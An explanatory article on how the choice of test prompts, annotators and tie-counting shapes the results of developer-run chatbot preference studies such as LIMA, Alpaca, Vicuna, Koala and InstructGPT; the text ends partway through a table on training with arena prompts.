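# Choosing test prompts and annotators in developer-run chatbot preference studies

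## How a chatbot preference study works, and what its headline number says

In a developer-run preference study, a chatbot's developers ask people to compare its answers with a rival's. The developers collect a set of questions, put each one to both chatbots, and show the judges the two answers side by side. The judges say which answer they prefer. The developers then publish the tally, usually to support a claim about a new model or training method.

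A chatbot is a program that replies in text to a typed question or request, called the prompt. It runs on a large language model, a neural network first trained on a huge quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After this stage, called pretraining, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example prompts paired with good answers and adjust the network until it tends to produce similar answers. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's own answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

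A script can check a chatbot's answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question. But much of what people want from a chatbot has no single right answer. Many different emails would work as an invitation to a book club, for example. Developers therefore ask people to judge the responses. Asking them to choose between two responses, rather than score each one, avoids having to define what seven out of ten means.

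Automatic measures can be a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model while tracking its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity rose during training, which is normally a reason to stop, but the answers improved according to ChatGPT's grades. The researchers chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

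### LIMA, and one comparison from prompt to verdict

LIMA is short for Less Is More for Alignment. Researchers at Meta and three universities made it by fine-tuning LLaMA, Meta's pretrained language model, on 1,000 prompts with answers. They used the version of LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and no RLHF. Of the 1,000 prompts, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. They then tested LIMA on 300 different prompts, 230 of which they had also written themselves.

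The study had five baselines, meaning rival models for comparison:

- Alpaca 65B, which the authors made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples
- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF
- Google's Bard
- Anthropic's Claude
- OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model available

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, judged the answers. The exercise was then repeated with GPT-4 as the judge.

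The study's scores are long out of date. The rivals' answers date from April 2023, and by November 2026 OpenAI was measuring GPT-6.2 Astra against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The design has aged much better. LIMA reports where its prompts came from, the question put to annotators and the full split of verdicts, so a reader can examine the study in detail. It also remains a standard teaching example. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, both use it to explain fine-tuning.

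In one of the 300 test prompts, a parent writes that their very bright six-year-old daughter finds the children at school boring, and asks how to help her make friends. The researchers sent this prompt once to LIMA and once to a rival model. Both models generate text partly at random, so each answer is one of many that the model could have produced. LIMA's answer opened with a compliment to the child, gave a bulleted list of suggestions (talk about friendship, encourage her interests, arrange play dates) and closed with reassurance.

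Next, an annotator judges which of two answers is better. The researchers show the annotator the prompt and the answers, labeled A and B. They ask the annotator to imagine needing help with this question from a super-intelligent assistant, and to say which answer best satisfies that need. The annotator can say that A is significantly better, that B is significantly better, or that neither is. The researchers then match the letters to the models and record a win, a tie or a loss for LIMA. The 300 prompts and five rival models give 1,500 pairs of answers.

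Before annotators compare any answers, the developers make four choices that can affect the verdict. They choose the prompts, and a set full of requests for advice favours a model that is good at advice. They choose the annotators, and a crowdworker may miss an error that a child psychologist would catch. They decide how much annotators can tell about which model wrote each answer. Hiding the source is called blinding, and without it annotators may favour their employer's model or the more famous one. Developers also write the instructions. If these tell annotators to reward whatever satisfies them, a warm answer with a mistake can beat a correct but dull one. Developers can make any of these choices in a way that favours their own model without meaning to.

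### What the annotators preferred, and what the authors concluded

The win, tie and loss columns below show the crowdworkers' verdicts as Zhou and colleagues published them. The remaining columns are calculated from those verdicts, except the last, which is calculated from GPT-4's.

| LIMA against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins + ties | Wins − losses | Wins − losses, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
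| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | +27 | +47 |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | +9 | +31 |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | −9 | −20 |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | −30 | −49 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | −39 | −47 |

Human annotators and GPT-4 both preferred LIMA to two of its rivals and ranked it behind the other three. Every gap was wider when GPT-4 was the judge. The LIMA paper also reports that human annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of two annotators calls a tie.

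From these results, the paper draws a conclusion about alignment, the further training that makes a pretrained model behave as its developers and users want. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment. Conversely, if a model tuned on only 1,000 examples can compete with the best, its knowledge must have come from pretraining, because so few examples cannot teach it much about the world. The paper has other evidence, including an experiment on a smaller model in which up to 16 times more examples from one source brought no improvement, but the claim that LIMA "competes" rests on the preference study.

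LIMA's comparison with Alpaca 65B is the cleanest of the five, because both models start from the same pretrained LLaMA and differ in their fine-tuning data. LIMA's 27-point lead is decent evidence that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can beat 52,000 machine-made ones. The other four models also had different pretraining, so LIMA's win over DaVinci003 and its losses to Bard, Claude and GPT-4 don't show how much fine-tuning contributed. GPT-4, for example, may have won because of RLHF or because it was a stronger model before fine-tuning.

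Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had precisely defined the hypothesis's terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics were arguing about different things. Critics had shown that on many tasks a model needs a great deal of further training before its performance levels off. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, given a pretrained model. For some tasks, they found that about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Their experiments support a version of the hypothesis without relying on LIMA's votes.

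### Three measures from one split

*W*, *T* and *L* are the shares of comparisons that a model wins, ties and loses, so *W* + *T* + *L* = 100%. Three summary figures are common.

- The **win rate** is *W*, the share of comparisons in which annotators strictly preferred the model's answer. For LIMA against GPT-4 it is 18%.
- The **win-or-tie rate** is *W* + *T*. Here it is 18 + 25 = 43%.
- The **win difference** is *W* − *L*, that is, wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons with ties included. Here it is 18 − 57 = −39 percentage points.

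With one verdict for each of the 300 prompts, this would mean 54 wins, 75 ties and 171 losses.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues used the second measure, the win-or-tie rate. They wrote that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This is correct, but the win-or-tie rate is always 100% minus the loss rate, so it also means that LIMA lost 57% of the time. By the same measure, GPT-4's responses were equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases (57% wins plus 25% ties). The two win-or-tie rates add up to 125% because both include the ties.

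Double credit also moves the point of parity, and I suspect this trips up more readers than anything else about the measure.

Two equally good models each have a win-or-tie rate above 50% if they sometimes tie, because ties count for both. If they tie a quarter of the time, each wins 37.5% and has a win-or-tie rate of 62.5%. In general, parity is (100 + *T*)/2, where *T* is the percentage of ties. LIMA's 58% against Bard is therefore a defeat, with 33% wins and 42% losses. Its 65% against DaVinci003 is a small lead, because parity there is 60.5%.

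A win-or-tie rate alone doesn't show how many comparisons a model won. A model with a rate of 43% could have won 43% of comparisons and tied none, for a win difference (wins minus losses) of −14, or won none and tied 43%, for a difference of −57. The win difference is also ambiguous, since +9 could mean 9% wins and 91% ties, or 54.5% wins and 45.5% losses. Only the full split of wins, ties and losses resolves the ambiguity, and LIMA reports it in the body of the paper.

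### The criticism of "equivalent"

The abstract drew sharp criticism in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*. Its author called the paper misleading and objected to lumping "equivalent" and "strictly preferred" together. The author also noted that the option counted as "equivalent" was worded as neither answer being *significantly* better, so an annotator who mildly preferred GPT-4's answer could properly choose that option.

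The post then estimated which way those mild preferences went. It assumed that preferences between the two models follow a bell curve, with LIMA's clear wins in one tail, GPT-4's clear wins on the other side, and ties in a band around the point of indifference. For 18% of the curve to lie on LIMA's side of the band and 57% on GPT-4's, the edges of the band must be 0.92 and 0.18 standard deviations below the average. The point of indifference is midway between them, 0.55 below the average, and 29% of the curve lies on LIMA's side of it. On this estimate, annotators forced to choose would have picked LIMA 29% of the time and GPT-4 71%. Cruder methods that don't assume a bell curve give similar figures for LIMA. Dropping the ties gives 18/75, or 24%, and splitting them equally gives 30.5%.

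Ties look unusually common in LIMA's study. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined human preference data across many pairs of models and found a median tie rate of 11.4%, with 90% of pairs at or below 22.9%. Ties were most frequent between closely matched models, but LIMA and GPT-4 tied 25% of the time despite being far apart. The word "significantly" in the answer options is a plausible reason, though the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

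The post also argued that human preference is a poor stand-in for what users care about, and that Zhou and colleagues should have run standard benchmark tests. A commenter thought this overstated, because benchmarks have faults of their own, including test questions that leak into training data, and GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. That seems fair, and winning 18% of comparisons against GPT-4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was a respectable result. But the objection to the wording still holds. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that evaluators "preferred" LIMA's answers 43% of the time, more than double the true win rate. Zhou and colleagues kept their sentence in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

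Other studies treat ties differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable with LIMA's. *LIMIT* (2023) reused the same 300 test prompts with GPT-4 as judge and left ties out of its reported preferences; under that rule, LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 would become 24%. The more recent *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses real work tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and scores the model's work as a win, tie or loss. GDPval's public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, charts the win rate by default and offers the other figure in a menu.

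## Test prompts written by the developers themselves

LIMA's developers wrote most of the 300 prompts on which they tested it. Zhou and colleagues divided themselves into two groups, A and B, and each group wrote 250 prompts inspired by their own interests or those of their friends. They used 200 of Group A's prompts as training examples, with answers they also wrote, and the other 50 as a development set, which developers use to compare versions of a model while they are still working on it. Group B's prompts were for the final test. The researchers discarded 20 as problematic, kept 230, and added 70 questions picked by hand from the most upvoted posts on AskReddit, a forum where people ask strangers questions.

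The researchers had different people write the training and test prompts, a good precaution that only partly worked. In a footnote, they report "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left shared assumptions about what people ask that show in the data. This is a form of leakage, meaning any route by which knowledge of the test prompts reaches the training data or the people who build the model. The researchers give no examples, so readers can't tell how closely the two sets of prompts resemble each other.

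### How prompts can favour a model without anyone cheating

People who work together tend to ask about similar things in similar words. One of LIMA's training prompts comes from someone who is about to present a first paper at NeurIPS and is afraid of being alone and overwhelmed. If a colleague in the group writing test prompts asked about nerves before a first job talk, LIMA would already have been fine-tuned on a very similar question, with an answer in the encouraging, bulleted format its developers preferred, while the rival chatbots were trained on other people's prompts.

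After months of trying out their own model, developers also have a feel for what it handles well, and those are the requests that come to mind as reasonable. A team whose model can't do long arithmetic may never think to ask for any.

After writing prompts, developers may discard some as garbled or impossible to answer, and a prompt is more likely to look defective if their own model does badly on it. Zhou and colleagues discarded 20 prompts, 8% of Group B, without giving their criteria or saying whether they had seen any answers by then. LIMA's win difference of +9 against DaVinci003 corresponds to 132 wins and 105 losses in 300 comparisons. In the worst case, LIMA would also have lost on all 20 discarded prompts, making the tally 132 to 125 in 320 comparisons, or +2. Nothing suggests that this happened, but discarding these prompts could in principle account for most of LIMA's lead, so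 developers should publish their criteria for discarding prompts.

Tuning decisions can have the same effect. LIMA's developers chose the final model from versions saved between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data, based on their answers to Group A's development prompts. This favours whichever version suits Group A's kind of prompt. If Group B's prompts are similar, some of the benefit carries over to the test.

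The development prompts also influenced the training data. Zhou and colleagues noticed that an early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. They added six training examples with specified structures, and LIMA's answers to other structured requests improved greatly, including one for a marketing plan, a task absent from the training data. Elsewhere they describe the experiment as removing examples from the dataset, which suggests that the six are among the final 1,000. Development sets are meant for finding and fixing such weaknesses, but the developers fixed one that their own colleagues had thought to test, and developers of rival models had no chance to do the same.

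### Changing the writer changes the result

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how well a model answers questions by writers who are absent from its training data. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model of the time, on three datasets written by crowdworkers. For OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they held back all the questions by a group of five workers and tested the model on those, and they did this for five such groups. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size, whose writers could also appear in the training data.

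Geva and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar writers had written harder questions. They took the most prolific workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that worker's held-back questions into the training data, keeping its total size fixed. Accuracy on that worker's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, another question set, so difficulty wasn't the main problem. The change was marginal in the third dataset, MNLI, which was much larger and had more writers. The researchers advise using separate writers for training and test sets, as LIMA's developers tried to do.

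The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. OpenBookQA's writers also composed the wrong options, so a model could learn the writers' habits and use them to pick the right one, but an open-ended prompt has no options. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. Three teams of scholars spent about a year writing and selecting training examples meant to make a chatbot's answers consistent with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Each team's leader then wrote 50 new test prompts. All three leaders compared the answers to all 150 prompts from a model trained with the scholars' examples and one trained without them. They didn't know which model had written which answer.

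The table gives the win rate of the model trained with the scholars' examples.

| Writer of the prompts | Leader 1 judging | Leader 2 judging | Leader 3 judging | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | 64% | 94% | 82% | 80% |
| Leader 2 | 18% | 44% | 38% | 33% |
| Leader 3 | 24% | 36% | 62% | 41% |

The models and judges are the same in every row. On Leader 1's prompts alone, the study would have reported a win rate of 80% for the new model. On Leader 2's alone, it would have been 33% against 21% for the other model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance in the choice of 50 prompts is unlikely to explain this gap, because each judge's 95% confidence intervals for the two sets don't overlap. The leaders also didn't consistently favour the new model on their own prompts. Leader 1 did, but across all the study's comparisons Leaders 2 and 3 gave it more wins on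 other people's prompts.

The reason Leader 1's prompts were so favourable is less clear. Familiarity may have helped, since Leader 1's team wrote half of the training prompts. But Leader 2's test prompts showed the smallest gain, even though an automatic measure of similarity in meaning placed them at least as close to the training prompts as Leader 1's. The training answers may matter more. Leader 2's team took 47% of its answers word for word from existing chatbots, against 0.2% for Leader 1's team, so Leader 2's examples may have been less useful for training.

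Sencar and colleagues also found that six of the 150 test prompts closely rephrased a training prompt, although the leaders had written them specially for the test. They calculated that removing these six would lower the new model's overall win rate of 51% by at most two points.

### How familiar LIMA's test was

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 of LIMA's test prompts and found that 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format, such as question answering, advice or letter writing. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the full set is probably between 74% and 93%. These formats are broad, and any large chatbot's training data would include question answering and advice too. The figure therefore shows that the test mostly asked for kinds of answer that LIMA had been trained to give, but not that its rivals lacked the same training. The researchers also fairly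 point out a possible advantage for some of the rivals, which were commercial products whose developers may have trained them on millions of real users' prompts.

To see how LIMA handled unfamiliar formats, the researchers added 13 prompts of the same kind to the other seven and graded LIMA's answers themselves. The prompts included requests to write a stand-up routine and to order a pizza. Of the 20 answers, 20% failed to meet the prompt's requirements, 35% passed and 45% were excellent, compared with 12%, 38% and 50% in the random sample of 50. The researchers concluded that LIMA appears to do about as well outside its training formats, but noted that the sample was small.

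Twenty prompts are too few to show whether LIMA does worse on unfamiliar formats. With four failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 8% to 42%. If the true rate were 12%, meaning no drop in quality, a sample of 20 would still contain four or more failures about a fifth of the time. If it were 30%, the sample would contain four or fewer about a quarter of the time. The result does rule out failure on most unfamiliar formats, since a model that failed that often would almost never fail on only four prompts in 20.

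More prompts would have narrowed the range, but the check would still have varied the format of the prompts and not who wrote or chose them. It also grades only LIMA's responses, so it can't show whether LIMA's results against other models depend on familiar prompts.

The 70 Reddit questions could have helped with both, because strangers wrote them and every model answered them. But Zhou and colleagues published only the combined results, which depend mostly on Group B's prompts because they make up 230 of the 300, or 77%. A model with a win difference of +15 on Group B's prompts and −10 on the Reddit questions would have an overall win difference of about +9, the same as LIMA's against DaVinci003. LIMA could equally have done better on the Reddit questions than on Group B's prompts.

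### Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Vicuna

LIMA's developers were following common practice. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a cheap way to make training data. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 example tasks, then showed a few at a time to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and had it generate similar ones until they had 52,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output taught it to follow instructions. To test this, some of the paper's authors wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email, social media and programming. Two of them then graded the answers on a four-level scale, with the models' names hidden.

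Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the test instructions resembled the 175 original tasks. For each original task, they found the most similar test instruction. These scores averaged 0.34, compared with 0.21 for an outside test set, a large collection of standard language tasks. Length may explain some of the gap, since two short instructions can overlap more easily than a short one and a long task description. Even so, one would expect this pattern when the same lab writes both sets.

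For *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), Stanford researchers started from the same 175 tasks, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the DaVinci003 of the LIMA study) to generate 52,000 examples, and fine-tuned a small version of LLaMA on them. They then tested the model on the 252 Self-Instruct prompts. They hadn't written those prompts, but their training data was generated from tasks written by the people who had. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

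That near-tie became famous, but with 179 decided comparisons, chance alone could shift the count by about 13 wins in either direction. Alpaca had also been trained on text-davinci-003's answers, so the two should be hard to tell apart on prompts like those in Alpaca's training data. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test might be limited in scale and diversity. *LIMIT* later called Alpaca's methods "tenuous" because Alpaca's developers had done the judging. When a Berkeley team compared Alpaca with its own chatbot, Koala, the result depended on which of two prompt sets the team used.

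For *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS, a group of students and professors from several universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The group considered the Self-Instruct prompts too easy, since the best chatbots could answer them all well. They instead devised eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and estimation problems, had GPT-4 write questions that "baseline models struggle with", and selected ten per category. GPT-4 also judged the answers. It preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions and gave Vicuna a total score 92% as high as ChatGPT's.

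Hard questions help separate good chatbots from better ones, but choosing questions that a particular rival finds hard biases the comparison against that rival. For example, two equally good models might each fail on 30% of questions, independently of each other. If a developer keeps only the questions on which the rival fails, the rival scores 0% on that set and the developer's model scores 70%. LMSYS didn't say which baselines they had in mind, or whether they had checked the questions against any model's answers. If the baselines were LLaMA and Alpaca, some of Vicuna's 90% comes from the choice of questions.

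Three months later the group introduced a new question set, MT-Bench, also in eight categories. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported that Vicuna lagged significantly behind on MT-Bench in coding, maths and extracting information from text. The first post had already mentioned weak maths as a limitation, but its headline score barely reflected it.

### Why developers write their own prompts

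Researchers outside the large companies often have no better source of test prompts than writing their own. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its instruction-following models partly on user data that outsiders can't see. A company that has such data may not be able to publish it, but it can publish its employees' prompts in full, which lets critics examine them.

Prompts that developers write themselves are also new to the models being tested, at least until someone publishes them. Wang and colleagues tested only an older OpenAI model on the standard language tasks because they thought the newer ones had probably been trained on that test set. They could include the newer models when they used their own instructions.

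Writers can also control how hard the prompts are and include requests that users seldom make. Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a follow-up to Alpaca, cautioned that its test instructions were representative of what live users asked but might not cover more challenging problems. LIMA's test set included 30 potentially sensitive prompts, ten of them with malicious intent. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30, but to only six of the ten malicious ones. In one case it recommended a drug for secretly sedating a neighbour's dog. A random sample of 300 everyday requests might have contained too few such prompts to reveal the problem.

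These are good reasons for developers to write their own prompts when testing whether a model can do a particular thing, but they are weaker when testing which chatbot people would prefer. That depends on how common each kind of prompt is in real use, and the developers' interests are a poor guide to that.

### From in-house tests to standard ones

Other researchers soon adopted these sets, mainly to compare small fine-tuning datasets. *LIMIT*, for example, used LIMA's. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) combined the LIMA, Self-Instruct and Vicuna sets with two others, from the Koala and WizardLM projects, for a total of 1,030 prompts. The first three sets make up 61% of these.

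Reusing another group's prompts removes one problem, because the people running the test did not write the prompts. A dataset can still have an advantage on prompts from its own makers, and Zhao and colleagues' results give a rare chance to check for one. They fine-tuned the same base model separately on three sets of 1,000 examples. One set was LIMA's, and the other two were examples with long answers, chosen from Alpaca's data and from Evol-Instruct, a collection of more complex instructions. GPT-4 judged the answers. The win differences below are the LIMA-trained model's wins minus its losses, calculated from the published percentages.

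| Test prompts | LIMA's data against Alpaca's longest | LIMA's data against Evol-Instruct's longest |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | −20 | −15 |
| Vicuna | −14 | −29 |
| WizardLM | −12 | −31 |
| Koala | −17 | −40 |
| Self-Instruct | −24 | −43 |

The model trained on LIMA's data lost every comparison. Against the Evol-Instruct model, it did much better on LIMA's own prompts than on any others, as a home advantage would predict. Against the Alpaca model, it did worse on LIMA's prompts than on three of the other four sets. The Alpaca model had its largest lead on the Self-Instruct prompts, which have the same origin as its training data, but the Evol-Instruct model also had its largest lead there. A home advantage may exist, but it isn't large or regular enough to stand out from the other differences between the sets. The choice of test set still clearly matters, as the gap in the right-hand column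 ranges from 15 to 43 points.

Researchers still use these prompts. *REFINE-AF* (2025) tested a new training method on the 252 Self-Instruct instructions, and its authors graded the answers themselves, as Wang and colleagues had. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) used the same five test sets as Zhao and colleagues to compare ways of choosing training examples, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On Alpaca-style data, a model trained on the 10% of examples their method picked had a win difference of +21.5 points against a model trained on all of them (reported as a "winning score" of 1.215, which is the win difference plus one).

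Using the same prompts makes papers easier to compare, and the old questions may still be hard enough for the modestly sized models that Han and Huang trained. But the prompts have been public for years, so anyone developing a selection method can try it on them repeatedly and keep the version that scores best. Han and Huang also combined the five sets into a single score, but the separate results would have been worth reporting, given the spread that Zhao and colleagues found.

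## Test prompts from the same source as the training data

Developers can take test prompts from a forum or a chatbot's user logs instead of writing their own. But if their model's training prompts came from the same place, the test may still favour that model. Researchers call such test prompts in-distribution. LIMA's test set contained some, since Reddit supplied prompts for both training and testing.

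### How the mix of prompts sets the win rate

A chatbot usually does better on some types of prompt than on others. Its overall win rate is an average of its win rates on the different types, weighted by how common each type is in the test set:

overall win rate = sum over all types of (share of type) × (win rate on type)

Suppose a chatbot wins 65% of its comparisons with a rival on conversational prompts and 35% on textbook tasks, with no ties. If 80% of the test prompts are conversational and the rest are textbook tasks, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%. If only 20% are conversational, it is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 35% = 41%. The chatbot beats its rival on the first test set and loses on the second only because the mix of prompts is different.

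With two types of prompt, changing the mix moves the overall win rate by the change in share times the gap between the two win rates. Here that is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. If the win rates were 52% and 50%, the same change would move the overall win rate by only 1.2 points. The winner can change only if the model is ahead on one type and behind on the other. A model that wins 65% on one type and 55% on the other wins overall on any mix. When there are ties, the same formula works for the win difference, and a difference of zero means the models are level.

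Training a model on data from the same source as the test prompts tends to raise its win rate on the types of prompt that are common in that source. Those types also make up a large share of the test, so they count heavily toward the overall win rate.

*Search Arena* (2025) shows how the mix of prompts affects human votes when there is no difference in training. The researchers used two arenas, public websites where people type their own prompts, see two anonymous answers and vote. They entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On an arena for ordinary chatbots, the version with search won 26% of 544 comparisons against the version without, lost 28% and tied the rest. On an arena for chatbots that search the web, models with search won 40% of 315 comparisons against the version without and lost 29%.

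The two sites differed in more than their prompts. On the second site, the version without search faced a range of other models, and users expected answers based on a search. Comparing prompt types within the first site avoids this problem. Voters there preferred the search version on factual questions and leaned towards the version without search on text-processing prompts, though the second difference could be chance. The near-tie on the first site therefore hid a real preference for the search version on factual questions, and a test set with more of those questions would have put that version ahead.

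### Repeated prompts and matching prompts

If the training data includes the test prompts, the model may reproduce answers it has memorised. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, calls this "training on the test set" and considers it clearly wrong. If the test prompts are new but of a kind the model was trained on, the model has had practice but still has to work out the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo calls this "training on the test task" and thinks it can be a legitimate way to improve a model.

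Developers can catch repeated prompts by filtering out test prompts that closely match the training data in wording or meaning. But the filter leaves in new prompts of the same kind as the training examples, and training on similar prompts can still help the chatbot answer them.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that matching pretraining data to test questions can help even when the data doesn't copy them. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity in meaning to questions from standard tests, and used the ranking to choose pretraining data. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, to their closest question.

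Test prompts from the same source as the training data can repeat training prompts or resemble them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 prompts that users of Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, had sent to models made by the company Cohere. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. A company that trained on one month's prompts would therefore have already seen some of the next month's prompts and many similar ones.

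### Koala's two test sets

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley compared their chatbot of the same name with Alpaca on two sets of 180 prompts. They had built Koala by fine-tuning LLaMA on several kinds of data, including about 30,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. One test set came from the Self-Instruct prompts that Alpaca's developers had used, and the other consisted of real queries that people had posted online. About 100 crowdworkers compared the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

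On Alpaca's set, the two models performed about equally well. On the Koala set, the crowdworkers preferred Koala's answer in nearly half the comparisons, and preferred it or called a tie in 70%. Koala therefore lost 30% and tied a little over 20%, for a win difference of just under +20. With that many ties, two equally good models would each win or tie about 60% of comparisons, so Koala's 70% is a lead.

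To avoid repeated prompts, Geng and colleagues removed any query that scored above 20% against a training example on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. They also removed coding questions and questions in other languages, which the crowdworkers couldn't judge reliably. But the remaining prompts were similar in kind to Koala's training data, and the researchers acknowledge that the better result on them is "perhaps not surprising".

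Koala's training data included all of Alpaca's examples, so both models had trained on prompts like those in Alpaca's test set, but only Koala had trained on conversations like those in the Koala set. The results are consistent with this difference. However, the team also trained a second version of Koala on the ChatGPT data alone, without Alpaca's examples, and crowdworkers slightly preferred it to the full version on both sets. If training on Alpaca-style prompts mattered much, the second version should have done worse on Alpaca's set. But the team removed other data at the same time, and says the difference may not be significant.

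The sets were also small. If each prompt received one verdict, the gap between the two results has a margin of error of about 18 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Taken at face value, the results mean that Koala's lead would range from nothing to almost 20 points depending on the mix of prompts from the two sets, but no mix would put Koala behind.

### InstructGPT on GPT-3's prompts

OpenAI faced a similar problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of the training prompts from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT on an OpenAI website, and the test prompts came from the same source.

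The researchers split the prompts by customer, so that each customer's prompts all went into either the training data or the test set. A company that writes advertisements might send the same instruction hundreds of times with a different product each time. A random split would have put near-copies of the test prompts in the training data. The researchers also removed prompts with long identical openings and took at most 200 from any one customer. The test set had 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers, an average of 1.8 each.

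Splitting by customer deals with repetition and individual habits, but all these customers had chosen to use InstructGPT and wrote prompts that suited it. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. GPT-3 is better at continuing text, so its users would start a text for it to continue, such as a list titled "Baby name ideas for a boy" with Alfred and Theo as the first two items and the third left blank. Ouyang and colleagues say that the InstructGPT prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

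The InstructGPT researchers tried two remedies. The first was to give GPT-3 a prefix, a standard text placed before every prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one that scored best according to a model trained to predict annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time against GPT-3 without the prefix, and 71% of the time against GPT-3 with it. Adding the prefix therefore lowered InstructGPT's win rate by 14 percentage points.

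The second remedy was to repeat the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The researchers left out the prefix because these prompts already suited GPT-3. The ranking stayed the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. InstructGPT's win on prompts written for GPT-3 is much stronger evidence than another win on prompts from its own customers would be, because a match with the training data can't easily explain it.

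The choice of training prompts seems to have mattered a great deal in another comparison in the same paper. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and another on about as many from T0, a similar collection. They compared both with a GPT-3 model that had supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts written by customers and OpenAI's contractors. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model won only 30% of its comparisons with this third model, and the T0 model won 27%.

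Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why FLAN and T0 were weak. First, public collections of prompts favour tasks that a script can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Second, public collections may lack variety. The training answers differed too, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the prompts alone.

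A different test set could also have made InstructGPT look worse. RLHF at first lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the training to limit the drop. Someone who mainly wanted translations would have had less reason to prefer InstructGPT.

### Training on arena prompts

Whereas the Koala and InstructGPT studies compared models that differed in several ways, Singh and colleagues changed only the training data. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each on about 166,000 examples. The share of examples from Chatbot Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection. Each copy answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test set that the arena's organisers had selected from users' prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared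 these answers with answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also tested the three copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on arena prompts | MMLU score |
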